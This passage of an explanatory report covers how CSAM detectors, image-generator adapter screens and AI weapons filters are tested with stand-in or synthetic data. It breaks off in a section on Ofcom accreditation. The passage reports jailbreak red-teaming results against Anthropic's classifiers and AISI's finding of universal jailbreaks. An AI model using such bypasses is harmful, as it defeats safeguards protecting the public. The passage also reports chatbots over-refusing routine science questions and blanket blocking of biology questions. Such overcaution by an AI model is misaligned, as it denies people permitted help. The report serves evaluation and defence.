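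The earliest detectors mostly looked for bare skin. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tools performed on the Brazilian police dataset described earlier. NuDetective, a nudity detector, caught 41.2% of the CSAM. A system by Macedo and colleagues, which paired Yahoo's pornography detector with an age estimator, caught 64.6%.

Results on stand-in images are easy to mistake for results on real ones. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) used no abuse images. It tested Yahoo's detector on 6,000 lawful images, half of them adult pornography, and the detector classified about 74% correctly. The main aim was to measure how fast the detector ran on different computers, because it was one module of a European police tool that also examined file names, faces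 and ages. The 74% doesn't show how many abuse images the police tool would catch.

A public test now exists for one part of the problem, deciding whether an image shows a child. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) labelled 10,000 captioned web images by how old the people in them looked. The images include drawings, statues and people whose faces are hidden, and 1,675 show a child. Amazon's age estimator, which needs a visible face, found 64.1% of those. Adding a language model that read the captions raised this to 75.3%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. The researchers published links and hashes for the images.

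These labels were much easier to agree on than labels for abuse images. After discussing their differences, the two annotators disagreed about only 63 of the 10,000 images. Police coders often disagree about adolescents, so a good score on this test may not carry over to the hardest cases.

### A protocol for limiting contact with abuse images

Coelho and colleagues presented their protocol in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It has five steps:

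1. Researchers and police discuss what the real images look like and choose a proxy task.
2. The researchers define the task and the public data for training and testing.
3. They test existing methods on the public data.
4. They develop a better method, still using public data.
5. The police run the best model on real images, and the results help everyone choose the next task.

The model is therefore tested on abuse images only at the end, and Coelho and colleagues ran those experiments just once in their project. This reduces the burden on police staff and prevents researchers from tuning a model to the test images. Keeping the images out of training also stops the model from leaking them. According to the paper, the UK government forbids even the police to train models on its Child Abuse Image Database.

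The researchers tried the protocol on indoor scenes because abuse images seldom show public places. Their model turns each picture into a list of numbers. Given five labelled examples of each kind of room, it assigns a new picture to the kind whose examples are most similar. The police can supply their own examples without retraining the model, so its weights contain nothing from abuse images and agencies can share the model.

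The new model correctly classified 69.25% of public photographs of eight kinds of room. An earlier model by Valois and colleagues, trained on the entire public training set, scored 71.6%. A federal police agent then labelled 374 random images from a police collection to test the new model further. Its balanced accuracy on these, the average of its accuracy on each kind of room, was only 43.43%. The older model scored 36.7%, even though it had done better on the public photographs.

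The older model had probably adapted too closely to the public photographs. Police officers told the researchers that the bedrooms in the public collection look like pictures from a magazine. When the new model's five examples of each room came from the police images instead, it classified 63.38% correctly, although this average may not be fully comparable with the 43.43%.

Recognising rooms was also a poor way to detect abuse. The model was 65.40% accurate on equal numbers of CSAM and other images from the Brazilian police dataset. Ernesto and colleagues report a true positive rate of 91.0%, which implies a false positive rate of about 60%. Coelho and colleagues expect police to combine several proxy models and discourage researchers from testing on proxies alone.

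### Combining the tasks

Ernesto and colleagues combined proxy models in this way and tested the result on the same police dataset. Their system works in three stages:

1. Seven existing models analyse each image for nudity, objects, body pose, age and gender, skin tone and type of scene (two models).
2. Software joins the models' internal descriptions into 7,041 numbers and compresses them to 753.
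3. A small classifier made of decision trees learns from the police labels which patterns indicate CSAM.

Only the last stage, a small classifier, is trained on abuse images, so it has to stay with the police. The researchers can share the code and the seven models. An outsider can therefore rebuild most of the system but cannot reproduce its decisions.

The paper's headline balanced accuracy of 91.9% is the highest score on validation images among all 127 combinations of the seven models. On separate test images, the same combination scored 87.0%, with a true positive rate of 84.0%. DINO, a general-purpose image model, scored 86.1% on those test images, and with only about 430 of them the difference could easily be chance. The proxy models still have the advantage that an investigator can see whether nudity, pose or the room contributed most to a decision.

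Nudity alone scored 90.5% on the validation images, while age and gender alone scored 52.1%, barely better than chance. This fits the earlier warning that a classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising only nudity. Only 286 of the 1,302 images that are not CSAM show adult pornography. If those were the only lawful images containing nudity, a perfect nudity detector that ignored age would flag every CSAM image and 22% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 89%.

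An auditor could expose this weakness with lawful images alone, by running the classifier on adult pornography and counting how many images it flags. A police expert also noticed that the nudity model placed pictures of young girls in swimwear close to adult pornography, but those of boys farther away. An auditor could use lawful beach photographs to test whether the finished classifier wrongly flags photographs of girls more often than those of boys.

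The systematic review *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets* found that the field concentrates on algorithms and neglects the diversity and fairness of its data. The Brazilian team has at least made future comparisons easier by giving the police fixed training and test sets to use with other classifiers.

### Why test with a child wearing glasses?

Some audits must test whether a model can combine two concepts, because testing each one separately cannot show this. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data would prevent it from producing CSAM. They could not ethically or lawfully try to produce any, so they tested instead whether the generator could still produce images of a child wearing glasses.

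American law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Removing known CSAM from the training data is not enough to prevent a generator from producing it, because generators can sometimes combine things they have only seen separately, such as children and sexual conduct. The proxy replaces the sexual conduct with glasses. The generator still has to combine a child, which the filter should have removed, with something that remains in the data. People can also look at the results without being harmed.

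The best of more than 20 methods for detecting children found 94% of them. If 5% of a billion training images showed children, it would miss three million of those images. Generators trained on filtered data produced a child in glasses within 12 prompts with high probability, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection when users can only send prompts, and none when they can retrain the model.

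The proxy is good evidence that a filtered generator can still produce images of children in new combinations, but it does not show how many prompts it would take to produce CSAM. Developers have no reason to remove glasses from their training data, but many remove sexual content, which could make the real combination harder to produce. Training on a lot of adult pornography might make it easier. Anyone who proposes a proxy should state what it shares with the real target and what it lacks, as in this table.

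| Proxy | What it shares with abuse images | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adult pornography | Nudity and sex | Children |
| Everyday photographs of children | Children of various ages | Sexual content |
| Photographs of rooms | The setting | People, and often untidy or badly lit homes |
| A child wearing glasses | A child combined with something else | Sexual content |

### Screening image generators without making images

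Because testers cannot legally prompt a generator for CSAM, two research teams have examined adapters, which are small files of weight changes that specialise a generator in a subject or style. CivitAI, a site for sharing adapters, has reported hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month. The teams built safety classifiers that examine how an adapter changes the generator's internal numbers, so nobody has to produce an image.

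#### The British study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked only with harmless adapters. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from a simple model of what an adapter does to one of the generator's weight matrices:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

Here *a* is the input pattern that activates the change, *w* is the direction in which the adapter shifts the output, and γ is the strength of the shift. For an input *x*, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w to the output, so the shift always lies along *w*. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers this direction from ΔW without running the generator. Real adapters make more complicated changes, so the method takes the strongest direction in each of 16 matrices and joins them into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier learns from these lists to tell what an adapter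 was trained on.

The researchers trained 957 adapters in seven categories for their main test. They trained 300 on AI-generated faces of children, youths or adults, and the other 657 on subjects such as birds, textures and land cover. Apparent age stood in for CSAM, and the method distinguished the three age groups among the 300 face adapters with an AUROC of 0.993.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers had three age groups, so they calculated the AUROC for each group against the other two and averaged the results.

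A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision. Suppose a hypothetical website hosts 10,000 harmless adapters and one harmful one. If 70 harmless adapters score higher than the harmful one, the AUROC is 0.993, but a reviewer who started with the highest scores would have to examine those 70 before reaching the harmful one.

The age detector gave reasonable results on unfamiliar material. It did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 harmless adapters unrelated to age. When the researchers trained new adapters on mixtures of adult and child images, the detector's "child" score rose with the share of child images.

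However, all 300 face adapters came from the same image dataset, so this test did not show how well the detector would work on adapters from a different one. The researchers could check this for birds, which appeared in two datasets. A bird detector trained on both had an AUROC of 0.957. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its AUROC dropped to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. Offenders' adapters would probably differ from the training examples much more than the two bird datasets differ from each other.

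Most adapters trained on children's faces are probably lawful, so recognising them is not the same as recognising CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee the method would work on adapters that combine children with sexual content.

#### The American study

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn tested real CSAM adapters in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026). Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into a generator with the adapter attached and records the activity of the generator's middle layers over several processing steps. It stops before the generator produces an image. The recordings are averaged over many noise samples and passed to a classifier trained on labelled adapters.

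The researchers first used adult pornography as a proxy. They trained 1,000 adapters on it and 1,000 on ordinary images, varying the training settings so that the classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart. This mattered because, on adapters from CivitAI, a simpler classifier had partly learned how people usually train adult adapters instead of what the adapters depict.

The final test used 126 CSAM adapters for three generators. Unnamed "authorized entities" held these adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. To avoid helping people find the adapters, the researchers do not say how they were obtained or verified, so outsiders cannot check the labels. About 1,000 adapters from CivitAI served as the ordinary and adult examples.

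| Generator | CSAM adapters | Caught | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 4% |

The last column is the upper 95% confidence limit, calculated as it was earlier for zero false positives. The limit may be too low if one person made several of the adapters.

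Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying these adapters, but the figure is a true positive rate and does not include false positives. It also comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the adapters into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. The classifier had not trained on the adapters in each test, but they came from the same small collection as its training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that the results do not show near-perfect detection in real use.

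On a large website, even a false positive rate of 1% could produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The classifier also flagged some of the adult adapters as CSAM, including 1.90% of those for FLUX.1-dev. The researchers suspect that some of the flagged adapters were trained on CSAM, but only a lawful investigation could confirm this.

#### Which method is better?

Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their harmless adapters, and which one did better depended on the proxy. Their own method had a higher AUROC on age (0.993 against 0.967 for Gaussian probing), but Gaussian probing did better on the full set of seven categories (0.986 against 0.976). Neither result shows which method would catch more CSAM adapters. The organisations that hold the 126 real ones could find out by running both methods on them, and Africa and colleagues hope that law enforcement and online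 safety teams will test their method in more realistic conditions.

### Could auditors use synthetic images?

Realistic AI-generated abuse images are themselves illegal in many countries, including Britain and the United States, which limits their use as a substitute test set. The law on drawings and other fictional depictions varies more between countries.

There are several reasons to ban generated images of child abuse. Creţu and colleagues point out that a generated image can show a recognisable child, damaging that child's reputation and mental health, and can victimise survivors of abuse again. Realistic fakes can also hinder investigations of real abuse, and their spread may make people less sensitive to the exploitation of children. If an auditor's test images leaked, they could cause these harms even if the auditor meant well.

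Such a test set would also have scientific weaknesses. A classifier might learn to recognise traces left by the generator. Its true positive rate on those images could then be much higher than on photographs or on images from a newer generator. Police and hotlines already receive AI-generated CSAM in reports, so they can test classifiers on it without creating more.

Lawful synthetic images are more useful. Kireev and colleagues list two public datasets of AI-generated children's faces, one with 188,000 images. Researchers who use these don't need to collect photographs of real children from the web without consent. They can also change one feature at a time, for example by showing the same invented face at different ages or in dimmer light. But an invented person has no true age, so these images can only test whether a classifier agrees with people about how old someone looks.

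An auditor can edit ordinary photographs into partly synthetic images that are more like the material police see. For example, the auditor could darken or blur a lawful picture of a clothed person, hide the face, or replace a tidy bedroom with a cluttered one. If a model's age estimate changed from 12 to 20 when the light changed, the auditor would have found a serious fault without using any abuse images. But the auditor must never edit a photograph to sexualise a child, because that could turn a lawful image into CSAM.

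Childhood photographs donated by adults would come with the person's real age, which synthetic faces lack. Donors could give informed consent for pictures of themselves, state their age in each one and withdraw the pictures later. An auditor could then measure how often a model mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult. Harmless holiday and birthday pictures could also be used to test for false alarms, the kind of mistake that could get an innocent family reported.

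Donated photographs also have limits. Today's adults were photographed as children with older cameras, and volunteers may not represent all ethnic groups or countries. Other people in the photographs may not have consented. The auditor would also have to screen out nudity, so the collection could never contain the combination that a CSAM classifier is supposed to detect.

### Does a proxy predict results on real images?

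A CSAM classifier that works correctly labels every lawful image harmless, so an auditor cannot use lawful images to measure its true positive rate directly. A test with stand-in images has to examine either one of the classifier's components, such as the age estimator, or a version retrained for a different task. An auditor who sees only the classifier's final decision can run neither test. Even with the developer's help, the auditor needs evidence that results on stand-in images predict results on abuse images.

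A police force or hotline could test whether stand-in images can replace real ones by running several classifiers on both inside a secure facility. The classifiers should have different designs, since versions of one model would probably agree anyway. The auditor sets every threshold before the test. The facility then reports each classifier's miss rate (100% minus the true positive rate) on the real images and its error rate on the stand-ins, without releasing any images.

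In this invented example, the proxy test measures how often each classifier's age estimator mistakes a child in a lawful photograph for an adult, while the real test measures how many abuse images the complete classifier misses.

| Classifier | Children taken for adults (proxy) | Abuse images missed (real) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 18% |
| B | 6% | 22% |
| C | 9% | 31% |
| D | 12% | 35% |
| E | 20% | 52% |

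The five classifiers rank in the same order on both tests, so a buyer could use the proxy to choose the best of them. But a regulator that required a miss rate below 5% and relied on the proxy would approve classifier A, which misses 18% of abuse images. No single multiplier would correct the proxy figures, because the real miss rate is 4.5 times the proxy figure for A and only 2.6 times for E.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

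ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

*n* is the number of classifiers and *d* is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. In the example, every *d* is zero, so ρ is a perfect 1. If A and B swapped places on the real images, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would still be 0.9, but the buyer would have chosen the second-best classifier. An auditor should therefore publish both columns of results as well as the correlation.

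Comparing only a few classifiers proves little about a proxy, because two unrelated tests would rank two classifiers in the same order half the time. They would rank five in the same order only once in 120 times. Coelho and colleagues found a reversal between two room classifiers, which shows that a proxy ranking can fail but not how often. NIST's face recognition tests compared more programs, and results on visa photographs were a similarly poor guide.

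The facility should also compare the results separately for each age group, because a proxy might predict performance well for young children but badly for adolescents.

A proxy that passes the comparison may not stay valid. Once buyers rely on a public proxy test, developers have a reason to train on similar pictures, which can raise their scores without making the classifiers better at finding abuse images. The facility would therefore need to repeat the comparison with new classifiers and recently confirmed abuse images.

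## Can synthetic text replace secret or hazardous examples?

Lawful photographs cannot contain the material a CSAM classifier is supposed to find. Developers of chatbot filters, however, can write harmful test examples themselves, because an invented request for help with a weapon is still the kind of request the filter is supposed to catch. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that monitors the American nuclear stockpile, to build a safety classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

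### A filter built from a list of warning signs

NNSA knows what a worrying question about nuclear weapons looks like, but it has to keep much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic has real conversations but has to protect its users' privacy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began testing in April 2024 whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and did so in a top-secret environment. After a year of these tests, the two started work on the classifier, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August 2025. Anthropic describes the steps in its announcement:

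1. NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
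4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

### How much can 300 prompts prove?

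Anthropic's announcement does not say how many prompts were concerning, but the percentages imply an answer. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, since there were no false positives. If *h* is the concerning share of the test set, then

0.052 × h = 0.038

and *h* is about 73%. A set of 300 would have contained roughly 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

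The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate then runs from about 91% to 97%, which is reasonably narrow. The false positive rate is much less certain. By the 3/n rule, no errors on 81 harmless prompts means only that the rate is probably below 3.7%.

The test is consistent with a false positive rate of zero and with one of 3.7%. Suppose a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would flag about 95 of the 100. If its false positive rate were zero, every flag would be correct. If the rate were 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, and only roughly 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

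Even these limits assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts generated from the same example resemble each other, so a classifier that misses one will often miss its siblings. If each example produced *m* prompts, and the results for those prompts have a correlation of ρ, then *n* prompts provide only as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If there were ten prompts per example, with a correlation of 0.3 among them (both figures are invented for illustration), the 219 concerning prompts would provide only as much information as about 59 independent ones. The interval for the true positive rate would widen to 86–98%.

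Anthropic also tested and refined the classifier repeatedly, and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused the old ones, the test was easier than one using withheld prompts would have been. NNSA's reviewers apparently saw the classifier's scores when they checked the labels. Dutch police reviewers agreed with each other more often when they could see earlier votes. NNSA could avoid this kind of influence by labelling each prompt before anyone runs the classifier.

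### What real conversations added

Anthropic then ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier's false positive rate was therefore above zero in real use, but Anthropic did not publish it.

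The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They did not know the classifier was running, so the test was fair in that respect, but Anthropic does not report how many of their prompts it missed.

Measuring the true positive rate on real traffic would be harder, because someone would have to read a sample of unflagged conversations and recognise the concerning ones. That requires both NNSA's secret knowledge and access to users' conversations. NNSA staff could in principle review the conversations on Anthropic's premises, but users might reasonably object to a weapons agency reading them.

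### Training examples written from rules

Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons start from general written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains the method, as used in the predecessor of the system described earlier. The rules, called a constitution, list harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is listed as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

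A language model without safety training wrote questions that covered the rules, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any answers that were refusals. Software then produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by imitating known jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless text collected from contractors, because they did not use customers' conversations. They then trained one classifier to read users' questions and another to read the chatbot's answers.

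The rules that define harmless content matter as much as those that define harmful content. A classifier trained only on harmful chemistry and everyday small talk could learn to flag all chemistry. Examples of harmless chemistry teach it where the boundary lies, and outsiders who can read the rules can see where the developer meant to put it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier built in the same way, publishes its list of harmful categories, which covers designing nuclear or radiological weapons in one line. With a rule that short, the text generator has to fill in what such a conversation looks like, whereas NNSA could supply examples.

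Synthetic text is not always safe to share. A classifier that screens a model's answers has to learn from harmful answers, and if those are accurate, they are as dangerous as a leaked document. Accurate answers about nuclear weapons could also be classified information as soon as a model writes them. Questions are usually less dangerous than answers, so an outside tester could more easily obtain a set of questions than the answers used to train the classifier.

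Developers can revise a constitution quickly, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology questions and diverted users to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules over several weeks with expert advice, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. Diversions to the less capable model then fell by about 85%.

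Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful content, but it gives no true positive rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from distinguishing harmful from harmless content more accurately and how much came from blocking less.

### Large tests and human attackers

A developer can generate far more than 300 test examples. *Exstill* (2026) summarises one of Anthropic's tests, in which 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The margin of error on the 4.4% figure is only about 0.4 percentage points.

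However, a larger test set does not correct for what the generator left out. Suppose that 80% of real misuse resembles the nuclear prompts in the test set, and the classifier catches 94.8% of it. The other 20% takes forms nobody thought to include, and the classifier catches half of that. Its overall true positive rate would be about 86%, but a test on a million more prompts like those already in the set would still measure 94.8%.

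Human attackers can find some of the kinds of examples that synthetic text misses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifier, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. One apparent success came from a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifier, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

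Results from human attackers are harder to turn into error rates because serious failures are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on an older design with two in 226,000 on a newer one. The rate fell by more than half, but if the designs were equally robust and the vulnerabilities independent, the newer one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the newer design is better, despite the large number of attempts.

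### What do system cards disclose?

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, names the classifiers that guard the model, including those for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, published in September, gives more detail on how the company tests the cybersecurity classifier.

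Anthropic measured that filter's true positive rate on labelled harmful examples, and the filter caught essentially all of them. The accompanying text does not give the number of examples. A test that a classifier passes completely also cannot show whether the next version is better. To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations with older Claude models and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. This gives a more realistic mix of harmless text than synthetic prompts would, but the labels depend on the model's judgement.

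The section on training data describes the data used to train Claude but not the data used to train the filters. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and hired outside testers for some of the others. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the cybersecurity filter and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything usable as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, so its success rate on similar harmful questions is probably below 3%.

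According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also screens for biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models in two stages: a fast classifier identifies the topic, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, citing its own tests and an internal and external testing programme.

A research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula has compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes clear that it did not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can identify missing figures but can't confirm the ones in the card.

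Error rates also don't show whether a filter is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging.

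Anthropic disclosed the failure itself. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The search found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate testing, and staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a random sample of the transcripts Sonnet 5 did not flag, which would have helped show how much it missed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

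### What government testers publish

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, have tested Anthropic's classifiers more closely. Anthropic writes that their red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and that it used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

AISI's published work on checking safeguards includes a February 2025 paper on principles for evaluating them and work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how people should report weaknesses. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a set of safeguards keeps the risk acceptably low. An auditor could use it to see which claims a developer needs to support with test results.

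AISI's published results are more general. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, though they had become harder to find. The differences between systems mostly reflected how much effort companies had put into their defences.

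Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from a report Anthropic published in August that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are. If so, a company's own tests, synthetic or human, are a poor substitute for skilled outsiders. Mowshowitz also doubts that AISI has come close to finding everything.

Most of the details stay confidential. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods. Anthropic redacted the public version of its May 2025 safeguards report, but still explains there that stronger classifiers look for jailbreaks after they happen and that some users have access without the blocking filters. Leading American companies have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, but the government did not publish the terms when it announced the agreements.

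Secrecy about working jailbreaks is easy to justify, for the same reason that auditors withhold lists of missed images. It is harder to justify withholding the number of prompts, who wrote them and how often two reviewers agreed on the labels, because those facts would help outsiders judge a test but would be of little use to an attacker.

### Shared prompts for outside testers

Other outsiders have built their own sets of synthetic or expert-written prompts. Synthetic prompts are generally lawful to hold, contain no private customer conversations and can be shared with vetted testers under an agreement. In the Gemini pilot described earlier, a secure enclave let evaluators use secret prompts without showing them to Google.

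GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is no agreed way to judge these safeguards. It recommends shared benchmarks that report results for each category of biological risk and false positive rates on harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a step toward such a benchmark. The non-profit tested 52 models from ten developers. The prompts include 144 harmless questions, some close to the boundary with harmful ones, as well as prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public but answer for verified researchers. On the prompts that models should refuse, the models' results differed by more than 90 percentage points.

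A common benchmark still needs enough harmful prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology questions and used just 15 prompts to check that they would refuse clearly harmful requests. A model that refused all 15 could still answer up to 18% of similar requests. Repeating the same 15 prompts would give a more precise result for each one, but we would learn little about how the model handles other harmful questions.

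These tests also measure a whole chatbot, which may refuse because of its training or because a classifier blocked the request. *RefusalBench* could identify the cause for Anthropic's models because all their refusals were returned marked as filtered content. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that its benchmark could not separate closed providers' classifiers from their other safeguards. To measure a classifier's error rates, an auditor needs the provider to return the classifier's decisions separately.

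### Does synthetic text predict performance on real text?

No published study appears to have tested a weapons filter on matched sets of synthetic and real conversations and compared the error rates. The clearest hint that the rates may differ comes from the nuclear classifier, which made no false positives on synthetic prompts but some in real traffic. LatchBio found a larger problem with harmless text. Systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio sells software to biologists, who would benefit from fewer refusals. Still, a test set with few routine laboratory questions could easily miss this problem.

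*Constitutional Classifiers++* used real text to set its thresholds. Its experimental versions refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude's live traffic. Public conversations give a better estimate of the false positive rate than synthetic ones, but they contain too few weapons requests to measure the true positive rate.

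Synthetic test text can also share quirks with the training data if the same language model wrote both, and a classifier may partly recognise that model's style. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by having their model write harmless answers as well as harmful ones, so style alone would not separate the two. An auditor could test for the problem by comparing true positive rates on harmful prompts written by the developer's generator, another company's model and human experts. A sharp drop on the experts' prompts would suggest that the developer's figure is too high.

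A company could also check how closely its synthetic prompts resemble real ones without showing anyone either set. It would train a simple model to tell them apart and publish only the AUROC. A value near 0.5 would mean the model could not distinguish them. A high value would be harder to interpret, since typing errors alone might identify the real prompts. The check works best for harmless text, because nobody has many confirmed examples of real people seeking help with nuclear weapons.

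Real text also changes after a test, as the news from the Middle East showed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method for detecting such changes on four text classifiers. The method detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the unchanged comparison streams. An alarm would signal that an operator should collect new test examples, but it would not show whether the classifier had become less accurate.

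Synthetic prompts are easier to generate than to label. For nuclear weapons, only people with access to secret information can reliably say whether a borderline question is concerning, and they may be unable to explain why. Reviewers from two national laboratories could label the same prompts separately and publish how often they agreed. The labels might have to stay restricted even though the prompts are invented, because a long list of them would reveal which questions the agency considers concerning.

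NNSA may not need to rely on shareable prompts. It has already run Claude in a top-secret environment, so it could run the classifier there on prompts too sensitive for Anthropic to see. Police can similarly test a detector on images that its developer is not allowed to hold. Anthropic would receive only the four counts. If the classifier did much worse on the secret prompts than on the synthetic ones, NNSA could warn Anthropic that its indicators had left something out, although it might not be able to say what.

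## What happened when a regulator had to choose a method?

Ofcom had to choose between testing detection tools itself and grading the evidence that developers send in. In December 2024 it proposed doing both. In May 2026 it advised the government to rely on the developers' evidence, and the government published its standards on 4 September.

The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom send a social media or search company a Technology Notice, an order to use a particular tool to find terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. CSEA is a legal category that covers grooming as well as CSAM. A notice about CSEA can apply to private messages, but a notice about terrorism can apply only to public posts. Ofcom or an assessor it appoints must first accredit the tool as meeting "minimum standards of accuracy", which the Secretary of State approves on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom writes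 in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) that it knows of nobody else who has tried to accredit such tools.

### The plan for independent testing

Under the 2024 plan, every tool would first go through an audit-based assessment of its developer's evidence. Tools that passed could then go on to independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or its appointee would run them on test data that it held. All tools of the same kind would be tested on the same data so that Ofcom could compare them.

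Ofcom expected the test data to be mostly harmless but did not want a fixed ratio of illegal to harmless items. It hired the consultancy PUBLIC to work out how the scheme might run. The result, Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), recommends using varied harmless data, including borderline cases, and illegal data from bodies that may lawfully hold it. The assessor would draw samples to cover different groups of people and the media each tool handles, such as images, video or text.

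Terrorist content would be harder to collect than abuse images. PUBLIC found no standard collection of it, and a foreign dataset might include material that is lawful in Britain.

One option in Ofcom's consultation was a percentile cut-off, which would have set the pass mark from the tools' own results. PUBLIC assumed that only 10% of applicants would succeed. With the 42 to 61 applicants it expected in the first round, that would mean about four to six accredited tools. A cut-off like this identifies the best tools available, but some would pass even if every tool missed at least half of new abuse images.

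### Three ways to run the test

PUBLIC compared three models for the testing stage.

| Model | Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
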